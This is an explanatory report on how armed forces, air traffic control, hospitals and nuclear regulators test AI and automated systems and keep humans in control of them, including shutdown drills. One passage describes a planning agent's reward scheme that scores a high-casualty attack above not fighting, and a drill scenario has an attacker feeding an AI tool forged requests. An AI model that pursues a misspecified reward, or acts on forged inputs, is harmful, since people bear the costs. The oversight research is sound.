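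Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that the Army deployed Patriot expecting missile attacks so heavy that the batteries would have to react faster than people could. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that only nine ballistic missiles threatened defended areas, and Patriot engaged all of them. Coalition aircraft, meanwhile, flew about 41,000 sorties. The crews' main task was therefore to avoid shooting at friendly aircraft, but the system and their training prepared them to shoot quickly at missiles.

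The board's task force concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. Units also could not combine data from different sensors, and the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft worked badly. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the task force called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Training exercises had already revealed the identification failures, so more exercises of the same kind would have achieved little.

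Waiting for rare errors to occur is also a poor way to find them. The task force estimated that, with about 60 Patriot units and so many flights, there were millions of occasions on which a unit could have observed a friendly aircraft. Two shootings in two million such occasions would be a rate of one per million. If testers flew friendly aircraft past a Patriot unit 10,000 times without a shooting, they could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate was below about 300 per million. They would learn much more by deliberately making the software misclassify a friendly aircraft and seeing whether the crew stops the launch. Battalion-level tests can do this with simulators that supply realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

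### What the crews could see and what they thought they had ordered

In 2004 the UK Ministry of Defence published its own inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at another battery. They had a poorer picture of the airspace than they should have, and about one minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry found that the crew had completed their training, but that it had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. An exercise with all the equipment in place would not have reproduced the most important part of their situation, the missing communications.

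The F/A-18 case involved a misunderstanding between levels of command. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that after the Tornado's loss, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby, which put a person back in control because nothing could fire until someone switched them to "ready". On 2 April, a false ballistic missile track appeared and a battery received an order to bring its launchers to ready. The order was meant as preparation, but the software was still in automatic mode, so the missiles launched.

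The people who gave the order used "ready" in a different sense from the one built into the machine. The RAF's call of "Tally ho!" transferred control clearly because pilots and controllers had used it together for years. The Army, however, had changed its launch procedure within days, during a war. An exercise would have exposed the danger only if it had combined the new procedure, the automatic mode and a false track.

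### Whether training could have prevented it

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, led much of the research that followed. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Major General Michael Vane, then the Army's chief of air defence artillery, had requested it because he worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation".

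Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, puts more of the blame on the Army than these phrases suggest. Designers automated control functions without thinking enough about what work would be left for the crew. That work required judgement, but training relied on rote drills. Operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify tracks, but developers did not fix the fault properly, and crews were not warned about it in training. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2017), since the crew may have a formal right to intervene but lack the knowledge to use it.

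Better training is therefore part of the answer, but an organisation can easily measure the wrong thing. When a Patriot unit later trained on a major software upgrade, Army researchers observed that it was completing the scheduled training events without meeting the performance objectives for individuals and crews, a shortfall that attendance records would not have shown.

*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the problem further back, to how armed forces buy and develop software. It compares the Patriot shootings with other cases, including the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* and a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the ship's crew, but later investigations also found problems with the navigation software. The Navy's review criticised designers' tendency to add automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment. This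 explanation is compatible with Hawley's. If sailors or Patriot crews had tried the software early in its development, designers could have changed it, and the military would have had more time to change the training.

Policy also affects exercise results. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, a shipborne air defence system, and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. An exercise result therefore applies to a system as used by a particular crew under particular rules. An army that buys software after a navy's successful trial still has to test it with its own people.

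### The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control

The Army is now testing a much larger change, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which will replace much of the network that a division uses to run a battle. It combines radios, computing hardware and a shared store of data with applications, some of which use AI. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes the sequence of tests.

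| Event | Unit | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy Sting | 4th Infantry Division | Monthly, August 2025 to March 2026 | Try parts of the complete system, with different tasks each time |
| Ivy Mass | 4th Infantry Division | May 2026 | Test at division level and reduce the risk of failure in the next event |
| Project Convergence Capstone 6 | 4th Infantry Division and allies | July 2026 | Use the system under combat-like conditions with subordinate units |
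| Lightning Surge | 25th Infantry Division | During 2026 | Try a second company's software on existing hardware |

This resembles the linked campaign that Kass recommends. Monthly events let soldiers report a problem and see a correction soon afterwards, and the division had months of practice before it faced an opponent. But the 4th Infantry Division may become a "golden crew". The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, and few of them are likely to get this much practice or attention. GAO found that the Army had no detailed schedule of which units would receive the system and when. It also found no estimate of the system's lifetime cost, though equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone costs more than $1 billion.

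The two divisions also use different software, from Anduril and Lockheed Martin. The Army intends every unit to have the same data capabilities whichever software it chooses. But an officer who moves from one division to the other may find a familiar warning in a different place or with a different meaning. Planners could test for this by transferring a few staff between the divisions shortly before a headquarters exercise.

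### Who can open what

Access rights became a problem early in the series. In October 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Army memo from September had called the NGC2 prototype "very high risk". The memo said that any authorised user could reach all applications and data regardless of clearance or need, and that the Army could neither see what users were doing nor verify that the software was secure. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, replied that the memo was part of a process for identifying and fixing weaknesses. Anduril, which led the prototype's development, said the memo described an outdated version.

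Finding such faults in a prototype is better than finding them in a war, so the Army's reply is reasonable as far as it goes. But these faults also affect oversight. A decision-rights table has little effect if any user can open the application that issues an order. Without a record of users' actions, evaluators cannot establish who approved what, and participants in an after-action review have to rely on memory. Before trusting results from an exercise, testers could log in as a junior clerk and try to open the commander's tools, then ask someone else to reconstruct the attempt from the logs.

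### What the evaluators found and what they had not tested

The Army Test and Evaluation Command assessed an Ivy Sting event held in January and February 2026. According to GAO, the command reported progress in AI applications and successful data sharing with other services and allied partners. It also judged that the hardware met the software's requirements and that communications were resilient and effective, although the event did not stress them to full capacity.

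That qualification weakens the finding considerably. Resilience is the ability to keep working under stress, and a network that works at moderate load may fail at full load, as the London ambulance system did. The evaluators wanted future events to simulate poor or missing connections and to examine how the data store and the cloud behave together under those conditions. They also listed security vulnerabilities and the translation of data between parts of the system as work still to do.

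A partial network failure may be the worst case for oversight, because staff may not notice it and switch to radio as they would in a total outage. If one brigade's link slows down, the division's map may continue to show that brigade where it was 20 minutes ago, and an AI application may keep planning from that map. Testers should delay one unit's data without announcing it, measure how long the staff take to notice, and record which orders they give in the meantime.

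Field tests also exposed older problems that a simulator would not have shown. In 2024 and 2025 the Army tested C2 Fix, a simpler upgrade that prepared the way for NGC2, with several divisions. Soldiers found that commercial equipment needed strengthening and waterproofing for mud, mountains and dense forest.

### Project Convergence Capstone 6

Capstone 6 took place at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert and ended on 29 July 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports that nearly 10,000 troops from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand took part. They tried more than 90 technologies, concepts and types of unit. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment played the enemy and could act freely.

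Temperatures reached 50.5°C, and batteries in drones and robots performed poorly in the heat. One drone malfunctioned in an early test. A Shadow drone stayed connected while the opposing force tried to jam it. These observations about equipment are useful, but there are no published figures on how the division's staff supervised the AI applications. With more than 90 things being tested at once, it would also be difficult to attribute a good or bad decision to any one of them. Although 10,000 people took part, the Army tested the new system in only one division headquarters, so the exercise provides one case for studying how a division's staff work.

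Colonel Jim Howard, who leads the British Army's trials group, said heavy jamming helped commanders find the limits of new systems and ways to operate when they could not rely on communications. Brigadier Karen Peek, who commands a British brigade, found the free opponent more demanding than a scripted simulation. Lieutenant Colonel Andrew Straatsma of the Canadian army said equipment tested in controlled conditions at home still needed testing in difficult environments alongside allies. The Army says it will use the results to decide what to develop or buy. Sharing them with allies would help, since allied staff will have to exchange orders with whatever systems it buys.

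In May 2025 the British Army took ASGARD, which links sensors, AI software and weapons, to the NATO exercise Hedgehog in Estonia. The Ministry of Defence said that ASGARD could cut the time for targeting decisions from hours to minutes. As with the DASH results, one can judge little about oversight from speed without also knowing how many bad targets staff rejected. In an alliance exercise, one country's software may also propose a target that is in another country's sector and falls under different rules. The organisers could propose such a target on purpose and record which headquarters takes responsibility for it.

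### Planning tools and the work that remains for staff

The Pentagon also tests AI across several major headquarters at once in its Global Information Dominance Experiments. It held four in 2023, numbered five to eight, with all of its combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, the series' director, said staff applied lessons within 24 hours during an event and every 90 days between events, according to Nextgov's *DOD’s emerging tech experiments will continue to support CJADC2, official says*. These quick corrections are good for the software but conflict with Kass's advice to keep the configuration fixed during an experiment.

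The ninth experiment, in early 2024, included a single-blind test, in which participants do not know which version they are getting, of an AI tool for logistics tasks such as choosing a vehicle to move supplies. Strohmeyer did not describe the set-up or the results, but headquarters could use the idea to study trust. Staff would review transport plans without knowing whether a person or the AI wrote them. If they catch more errors in these plans than in plans labelled as AI, the label is making them less careful.

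Capstone 6 included a planning tool called COA-GPT, which generates courses of action and lets leaders at several levels direct it by drawing on a shared map. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) says that the tool could reduce planning from hours or days to seconds. The laboratory issued this announcement during the exercise and included no results. Future research will cover how such tools change planners' responsibilities and which skills they will need.

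The Army should answer those questions before it relies on the tool. When a staff spends a day writing a plan, the logistics officer might find too little fuel and tell the operations officer, who changes the route. By the time the commander approves the plan, several people understand the reasons for it. A plan the tool produces in seconds may be just as good, but the staff has not had that conversation. Evaluators could ask each officer an hour later to explain the plan's main risks and what would make them abandon it, then compare the answers with those of a staff that planned by hand. Many Army units are also not built to use more data, according to Myers (2026) in *The Army wants its units to use more data*.

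Tools can also move a decision to someone outside the headquarters. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a West Point prototype meant to help small-unit leaders plan within NGC2. An AI agent practises a mission in simulation and learns from a points system. In the version for attacks, the agent gains 5 points for destroying the enemy unit and 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed, and loses 0.5 for each friendly soldier killed. Smaller rewards and penalties guide its movement.

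Suppose ten soldiers attack ten enemies, kill them all and lose nine of their own. Leaving aside the points for movement, the agent scores 5 + 4.5 − 4.5 = 5. If time runs out with no casualties, it scores 0. An attack with fewer losses would score higher, but this one still scores higher than not fighting. A lieutenant might accept such losses to save a battalion but refuse them for an unimportant village.

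The prototype has been tested only in early simulations, with squads of about ten soldiers and no vehicles, artillery or aircraft. Corbett plans a study with leaders to measure how much time and mental effort the tool takes. That study should also check whether leaders can see and change the value the tool assigns to their soldiers' lives, since a programmer currently sets it before the mission exists.

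## Trials in air traffic control, hospitals and nuclear control rooms

Air traffic controllers and doctors do their real work every day, whereas armed forces can rarely test a planning tool against a real enemy. Air traffic organisations and hospitals can therefore run shadow trials, in which an AI system receives live data but nobody acts on its output. NATS, which controls much of the UK's airspace, also gives AI systems an exam modelled on the one its trainees take. Nuclear regulators need to know how operators would cope with a reactor accident before one happens, so they rely on real crews in full-size simulators.

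### Project Bluebird's simulated airspace

Air traffic controllers already have tools that predict flight paths and warn of conflicts, but no system in operation decides what to tell pilots, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is developing AI agents that decide on and issue clearances, which are instructions to change an aircraft's height, heading or speed. NATS hopes that such agents will eventually advise its controllers.

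*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulator in which the agents practise, a copy of the airspace run by the London Area Control Centre. The team built it from records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. It covers all 32 of the centre's sectors, the blocks of airspace that controllers divide between them. Researchers choose a sector for the agent to control. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths, but once one enters the agent's sector, the simulator calculates its movements from the agent's instructions. The agent sees the wind forecast but not the actual wind, and the simulated pilots can respond late or misunderstand.

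The simulator also varies how fast aircraft climb and descend, because nobody can predict this precisely. For one week of Boeing 737-800 descents in 2019, the team's best single predictions of the rate of descent were wrong by an average of 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for the industry's standard model. Even the smaller error adds up to more than 1,000 feet, the minimum vertical gap between aircraft, within two minutes. An agent that plans for one exact flight path would be unsafe in real traffic, even if it did well in a simulator where every aircraft behaved as predicted.

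### An exam modelled on the trainee course

New NATS trainees take a five-month basic course, with about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Carvell and colleagues spent a year adapting it for AI agents in workshops with controllers and instructors. They call the result Machine Basic Training. It covers four of the six skills on which NATS grades trainees:

| Skill | What the agent has to do | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
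|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart sideways or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and make sure they will stay apart | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Give effective and timely instructions | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Foresee conflicts and prepare for them | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
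| Coordination | Hand each aircraft to the next sector as agreed | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The exam leaves out radio communication, because the agents send instructions through software, and "human factors", which include how a trainee copes with mistakes.

In the exam, the agent controls traffic in three half-hour simulations that it did not see during practice. An instructor watches, grades each skill on a four-point scale and writes down the reasons. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and gives the final grades. The agent must be satisfactory in every skill to pass. There is no fixed error limit, so a small, isolated slip will probably not fail the agent, but a repeated flaw in technique may.

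This makes the pass mark partly a matter of judgement, so it matters whether instructors agree. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 runs, some performed by human trainees and others by agents. The instructors' agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Carvell and colleagues call this strong, but it also means that a candidate's grade can depend on which instructor gives it, which is a good reason to have a separate assessor. The instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading people.

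The team also checked that the copied exercises were as hard as the originals, by feeding the instructions trainees had given at the college into its own simulator and comparing the flight paths. In each of the three exam exercises, at least 92 per cent of the aircraft stayed within limits suggested by instructors, and the team checked the rest by hand for conflicts that had appeared or disappeared.

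### Why the agents failed

The project has examined two agents, both of which failed in January 2025. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews and training materials. Falcon searches for efficient routes that satisfy the safety and handover requirements.

*Exploring the potential of AI*, an article from CANSO, the air traffic management industry's trade body, reports that Richard Cannon, who leads the project at NATS, blamed one agent's failure on a lack of processing power. The team had limited how far ahead this agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. It responded quickly but struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. Cannon concluded that the design was sound and the code needed to run faster. Even if he is right, an agent that cannot plan far enough ahead in the time available is not ready for live traffic.

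Processing power does not explain everything the assessors found. In three cases, Hawk failed to get an aircraft to its agreed height before the aircraft left the sector, and one miss was large enough to involve two other sectors. Its plans often seemed short-term. The developers changed its rules so that it spotted conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position in advance. When Hawk took the exam again in August, every aircraft left the sector at its agreed height, and Hawk failed only on safety.

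Neither agent had let two aircraft get too close, but the assessors failed them because NATS teaches trainees to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that remain safe if the controller says nothing more. For example, a controller might want an aircraft to climb through the height of another one crossing its path. If the predicted paths miss each other, the controller could clear it to climb all the way, but the two may meet if it climbs slowly or the wind changes. A careful controller first clears it to a level 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and lets it continue once they have passed, so the two stay separated even if the radio fails before the second instruction.

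Software that counts only aircraft that came too close to each other would have given both agents a perfect score, but the assessors counted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation by Hawk. This is the best argument for having experts watch the agent work, because they could see that some of the good outcomes had depended on luck.

Hawk's improvement between the January and August exams is real progress, but its extent is hard to judge. The developers had read detailed reports on the January exam, so if the August exam used the same exercises, some of the improvement may be specific to those exercises. Also, a person who passes the basic course is still a beginner and trains further before controlling live traffic.

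Exams designed for people also leave untested many abilities that almost any adult has. An instructor who passes a trainee can assume that the trainee would notice a frozen radar screen or ask for help when confused, but nobody can assume this about an AI agent with the same grades. Organisations that use a human exam for an AI system should add tests for such abilities, including recognising bad data.

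### What controllers thought of the agents

By November 2026, qualified controllers had also watched both agents in simulation and commented aloud. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, report that the controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. The findings are preliminary, and the paper does not give the number of controllers.

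For each aircraft, the screen highlighted the other traffic the agent was taking into account, which helped controllers find mistakes in its reasoning. Hawk, for instance, treated one aircraft as a risk because a faster one was catching up with it. The difference in speed was only 12 knots, so the faster aircraft would have needed 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles. The controllers considered the traffic irrelevant.

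Falcon also displayed its complete plan for each aircraft, which controllers found useful but "a lot to interpret". A supervisor with seconds to decide might do better with less information. One controller described becoming steadily more negative as an agent repeated the same failure. That reaction is reasonable while the agent is faulty, but it could persist after the fault is fixed, so evaluators should check whether controllers' trust recovers.

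### The live shadow trial planned for 2026

Project Bluebird planned to follow the exam with a shadow trial on live traffic. Karp and Iannotta described the design in *Aerospace America* before Easter 2025. The agent would receive, in real time, the same kind of information as the controllers at the Swanwick centre in Hampshire. It would send its instructions to copies of the aircraft in the simulator, and researchers would compare its performance with the controllers'. Data would flow only outwards from the operations room, so none of the agent's instructions could reach a real aircraft.

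In an earlier rehearsal using recorded traffic, an AI agent controlled the London Middle sector, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while human controllers handled the sector above it and commented on the agent's work. The Turing Institute called the results "promising".

It is unclear whether the live trial has taken place, and the partners have published no results from one. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) report in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* that in January 2026 the trial was still an aim and the one-way link for live data was still in development. They were also building an assurance case for the simulator, and did not yet claim to have shown that it was accurate enough for its intended uses. NATS's March 2026 progress report, *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace*, does not mention a live trial. The agent's "live trial" in Cannon's article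 was the exam, which used simulated traffic.

If the trial goes ahead, comparing the agent with human controllers will become difficult as soon as their instructions differ. If the agent turns a flight left and the controller does not, the simulated aircraft turns while the real one flies straight on. Ten minutes later, the agent and the controller are dealing with different traffic. Researchers could reset the simulation to the real positions every few minutes, which would let them judge single instructions but not a whole plan. They could also let the simulation run, but its accuracy would then matter more with every minute. Doing both and reporting the results separately would be sensible.

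### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals have more experience with shadow trials, which they usually call silent trials. The tool makes predictions about current patients, and the staff who treat those patients do not see them. A careful trial has seven steps:

1. The hospital connects a fixed version of the tool to live patient data and hides its output from the treating staff.
2. The software stores each prediction, with the time, before anyone knows the outcome.
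3. People who have not seen the prediction later establish what was wrong with the patient or what happened.
4. Evaluators compare predictions with outcomes, both overall and for separate groups, such as younger and older patients.
5. They count late and missing predictions, and test the tool on difficult inputs.
6. Developers correct any faults, and the hospital repeats the trial with new patients.
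7. The hospital decides, by criteria it set beforehand, whether staff may start to see the output.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires several of these checks before researchers can move on. Researchers in the United States must have an ethics board assess whether the tool counts as a medical device, check for bias between groups of patients, and document stress tests, such as giving the tool scans badly distorted by metal implants.

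The hospital also needs a rule for what to do if the hidden tool appears to have detected a danger that the staff have missed. Evaluators who review predictions only once a month will find out too late to help. If they review them daily, they may feel obliged to warn the doctor, which would end the silent trial for that patient. A reasonable rule would be to let a named doctor outside the treating team warn the team in an emergency, and to record and analyse those patients separately.

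A trial with infants shows how much a hospital can learn about a tool before anyone relies on it. *The silent trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) tested a model that predicts whether an infant with a swollen kidney has a blockage. Accuracy was measured by the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen infant with a blockage than to one without. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

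The model scored 0.90 during development but 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance. Kwong and colleagues found that the infants' ages had shifted, the balance between left and right kidneys had changed, and the images were in a different format. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients.

The repeat trials matter as much as the failure, because developers who correct a model until it does well on one group of patients may only have fitted it to that group. Good results on two independent groups are much more convincing. They still do not show that the tool helps infants, because the AUC does not measure what a surgeon would do with the score. Kwong and colleagues also found that patients knew too little about how the hospital would use the model in their care, and took this into account when designing the screen.

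Few hospitals can tell how their own silent trial compares with others. In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026), Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues found 891 articles published between 2015 and 2025, of which 75 met their criteria. The trials varied widely in terminology and in their reasons for running a silent phase, and there were no formal guidelines. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) adds that the measures of success varied hugely. A supplier's statement that a tool "passed a silent trial" therefore means little unless the hospital knows which outcomes the trial measured and what result would have counted as a failure.

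Melissa McCradden leads Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration that is writing guidance on silent trials. She told mivision, an eye-care magazine, that she would like these trials to become mandatory. That would be worthwhile for tools that affect treatment, provided that hospitals do not take a good result in a silent trial as proof that the tool is safe to use.

### The limits of every shadow trial

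A shadow trial cannot show how people will change once they see the output. Suppose 100 patients on a ward are about to deteriorate. Nurses working alone would notice 80 of them in time. In a silent trial, an alert tool flags 90. If the tool's misses are unrelated to the nurses' misses, the ward could get any of these results when it switches the alerts on:

| What the nurses do | Patients they help in time |
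|---|---|
| Check everyone as before and answer every alert | 98 |
| Check only the patients with alerts and answer every alert | 90 |
| Check only the patients with alerts and dismiss one alert in three | 60 |

The silent trial is the same in every row of the table, but in the last row the ward does worse with an accurate tool than without one. The table leaves out false alarms, which make that outcome more likely because nurses learn from them to dismiss alerts.

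It also cannot show what the system's actions would have caused. The air traffic trial has to simulate every aircraft that the agent treats differently. Medicine usually has no simulator for this, so if a tool recommends surgery and the surgeon decides against it, nobody learns how the operation would have gone.

Ordinary treatment can make a correct prediction look wrong. If a tool predicts that a patient will collapse, and a doctor who has noticed the same signs gives the right drug, the patient recovers without collapsing and the evaluators record a false alarm. The better the staff are, the more often this happens. Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking whether the patient needed urgent treatment, not whether the patient collapsed.

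*AI as an intervention* argues that hospitals should evaluate an AI tool as they would a treatment, by its effect on patients, ideally in a randomised trial. Silent trials, in which clinicians don't see the tool's output, can then help hospitals choose which tools deserve that expense. This seems right, because a tool that fails a silent trial will almost certainly fail in use, but one that passes may fail too.

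### Nuclear control rooms

Integrated system validation, a method used in nuclear regulation, tests how a crew behaves when it uses the system, which a shadow trial leaves out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the method in its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), known as NUREG-0711. The company applying for approval tests the crew, procedures, displays and controls together. Crews respond to simulated events, and the simulated plant responds to what they do.

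The simulator must closely reproduce the control room, including how quickly the plant reacts. Participants should be people like those who will run the plant, such as licensed operators, not trainers or engineers. To avoid overly favorable results, the applicant should not use its own designers, people who took part in earlier evaluations, or crews picked for being especially good. Both the normal crew and the smallest permitted crew must be able to cope.

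The applicant cannot test every possible event, so it tests a sample. The sample has to cover normal operation, accidents, failures of instruments and automation, and conditions such as fatigue and heavy workload. It also has to cover different kinds of task, including some for which procedures give only part of the answer. NUREG-0711 warns against filling the sample with scenarios that can only end well, are easy to stage, or follow a textbook accident. This warning would also be useful to anyone writing an exercise for an AI system.

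Before the test, the applicant states what it will measure and which results count as a pass. The criteria below are invented examples:

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Plant performance | The reactor core stays below its temperature limit |
| Crew tasks | The crew starts emergency cooling within ten minutes |
| Situation awareness | When the simulator pauses, operators can say which pumps are running |
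| Workload | No operator rates the workload above an agreed level |

Some measures determine whether the design passes, while others only help explain the result. If a crew misses a pass criterion, the applicant must find and resolve the cause before the commission's reviewers can accept the design, even if the average across the other scenarios is good. The applicant should also leave a margin, because performance is likely to vary more in a real plant than in a test.

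This is much stricter than the Bluebird exam, where an assessor weighs the errors afterwards. Strict criteria suit a nuclear control room because engineers know the temperature at which fuel is damaged. Good air traffic control is harder to reduce to numbers, so the exam needs more judgement.

The main weakness of the nuclear method is that it tests few crews. If six crews face the same accident and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The method relies mostly on hard scenarios and the study of near misses to reveal problems, so a report that records only that all crews passed omits the most useful evidence.

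The method can still support large changes in how people work. In 2021 the commission approved the reactor developer NuScale's plan for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room, after crews of that size had handled demanding scenarios in a simulator.

### AI in the nuclear control room

The commission's 2023 AI strategy distinguishes four levels of AI use, from lowest to highest: the software gives operators insight, works with them on a decision, decides under human supervision, or decides without human intervention. In September 2024 the US, British and Canadian regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It discusses how serious the consequences would be if the AI failed and how much autonomy the AI has, and it stresses human and organisational factors. It offers principles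 but no separate validation test for AI.

Much of the existing method would carry over to AI tools. If a plant added a tool that diagnoses faults, the applicant could include scenarios in which the diagnosis is wrong, late or missing, just as NUREG-0711 calls for scenarios with failed instruments and automation. The crew would pass only if it kept the plant safe despite the failure. Adding these scenarios would be demanding but manageable for a tool that only informs the crew.

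A language model may give two crews different answers in the same scenario, so one crew may face a harder test than the other. Evaluators could fix the answers in advance for some runs and let the tool work freely in others. Suppliers' updates also cause difficulty, as they do in any long series of tests, and a plant might reasonably refuse them until it has repeated the affected scenarios.

### The supervised stage

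After an exam, a shadow trial and simulator tests with real crews, an organisation still does not know how people will use the system in live work. In the next stage, staff see the output and may act on it, but a qualified person makes every decision. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study based on Project Bluebird, describes a fictional trial of this kind in one London sector. The agent's success in the preceding exam is also fictional.

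In this scenario, the agent recommends clearances, and the controller can accept, change or ignore them. Only the controller speaks to pilots. The agent cannot learn during the trial, so its behaviour does not change while it is being evaluated. A dedicated safety officer monitors the trial, and software records every recommendation and response. An oversight board sets the conditions for starting and stopping. The case study does not specify who may halt the trial, or on what grounds. NATS would have to settle this before the trial starts, because a safety officer who had to wait for the board to meet could not act in time to protect an aircraft.

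Live data may also be worse than the simulator's. A radar gap or an out-of-date flight plan could make the recommendations unreliable without any obvious sign to the controller. Evaluators should rehearse these faults in a simulator before the live trial, because planting them in real traffic would be indefensible.

Besides agreement, the records should show how long the controller takes to respond, whether they looked at the traffic first, and how often they change a recommendation. Evaluators should compare these from week to week. If response times and corrections both fall, the agent may have improved or the controller may have stopped checking. A simulator session with seeded faults, like the unsafe doses in the Imperial College experiment, would help show which.

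Hospitals can go further by randomly choosing which patients or wards get the tool and comparing patients' outcomes. They also need to keep monitoring the tool after the trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire clinical AI models in routine practice.

Even a long supervised trial gives limited evidence about rare dangers. An agent that makes 20 recommendations an hour for four hours a day needs 125 days to make 10,000. If no unsafe recommendation reaches a pilot in that time, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about three in 10,000. At 80 recommendations a day, that rate would still allow an unsafe recommendation about every six weeks. The trial can justify continuing under supervision, but it is far from enough to justify removing the controller, which is one reason organisations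 grant authority in stages.

Procter and Rouncefield (2026), who observed two UK operations rooms for *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, describe two ways to combine controllers and AI agents. The controller can run the sector with advice from the agent, or the agent can run it while the controller supervises. Trial results from one arrangement are weak evidence about the other, because a controller who gives every instruction has to keep track of the traffic, while a supervisor can lose track without noticing. UK controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified. Before moving from advice to supervision, NATS and its regulator would have to decide whether hours spent watching an agent count toward that minimum.

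## Practising takeover, shutdown and work without the system

An air traffic controller who supervises a good AI agent may go months without having to take over from it. Ordinary shifts then give little practice in handling its failures, so the organisation has to cause failures deliberately, in a simulator or on a copy of the system. The organisation also has to rehearse stopping a system that is still running.

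Staff can lose a system in several ways. Suppose the headquarters in the helicopter example now lets the AI tool order routine supply flights by itself while the duty officer supervises.

| What goes wrong | What the officer sees | Hardest part of the response |
|---|---|---|
| The tool crashes | A blank screen | Planning flights by hand |
| The tool loses its data link | A normal screen with old data | Noticing |
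| An attacker feeds it forged requests | A normal screen with plausible flights | Noticing, and finding records to trust |
| The commander orders a stop as a precaution | A tool that seems to work well | Being willing to stop it |

A crash is the easiest of these to stage but tests the least, because it is obvious. In the forged-request version, staff should also assume that the attacker can read their messages, so they need a paper contact list and a second way to reach people.

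### One drill from first sign to restart

In this invented drill, the white cell starts sending the tool forged requests at 02:00 that appear to come from a unit that left the area last week. The tool orders a flight that will take off at 02:19 and, in the scenario, fly into an ambush.

| Step | What happens | What evaluators time |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of trouble | 02:04: the departed unit's name appears on the screen | From the planted fault to the first visible sign |
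| Recognition | 02:13: the officer realises that the request is false | From the first sign to the first remark or action that shows someone has understood |
| Authority to stop | 02:24: after trying an old phone number, the officer reaches a deputy, who orders the stop | From recognition to a valid order |
| The stop | 02:27: an administrator disables the tool | From the order to the tool's last action, and to the crews' receipt of cancellations |
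| Manual fallback | 02:52: a planner issues the first flight by hand | From the stop to the first correct flight, then requests handled per hour |
| Return to service | 06:30: the operations chief approves a restart | From the repair to the approval, then errors in the first hours |

The officer had 15 minutes between the first sign and take-off, but the stop took 23. Finding someone with the authority to order it took 11 of those minutes. If the duty officer had held that authority, the stop would have taken 12 minutes. An alarm that made recognition instant would have cut the total to 14, leaving one minute to spare. Without separate times for each step, the headquarters might well have bought the alarm instead.

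Disabling the tool does not recall helicopters it has already sent. Evaluators should therefore ask the staff to list every order the tool has given since the fault began and cancel the bad ones, and should time how long this takes.

Some drills should contain a harmless oddity instead of a fault, so that evaluators can count unnecessary stops as well as late ones.

The fallback needs enough capacity as well as a quick start. Suppose 20 requests arrive each hour and a planner working by hand can handle eight. After four hours, 48 requests are waiting. If the restored tool handles 25 an hour while 20 new ones keep arriving, clearing the backlog takes almost ten more hours. A drill that ends when the planner issues the first flight would not reveal the backlog or the need for a rule on which requests the planner should handle first.

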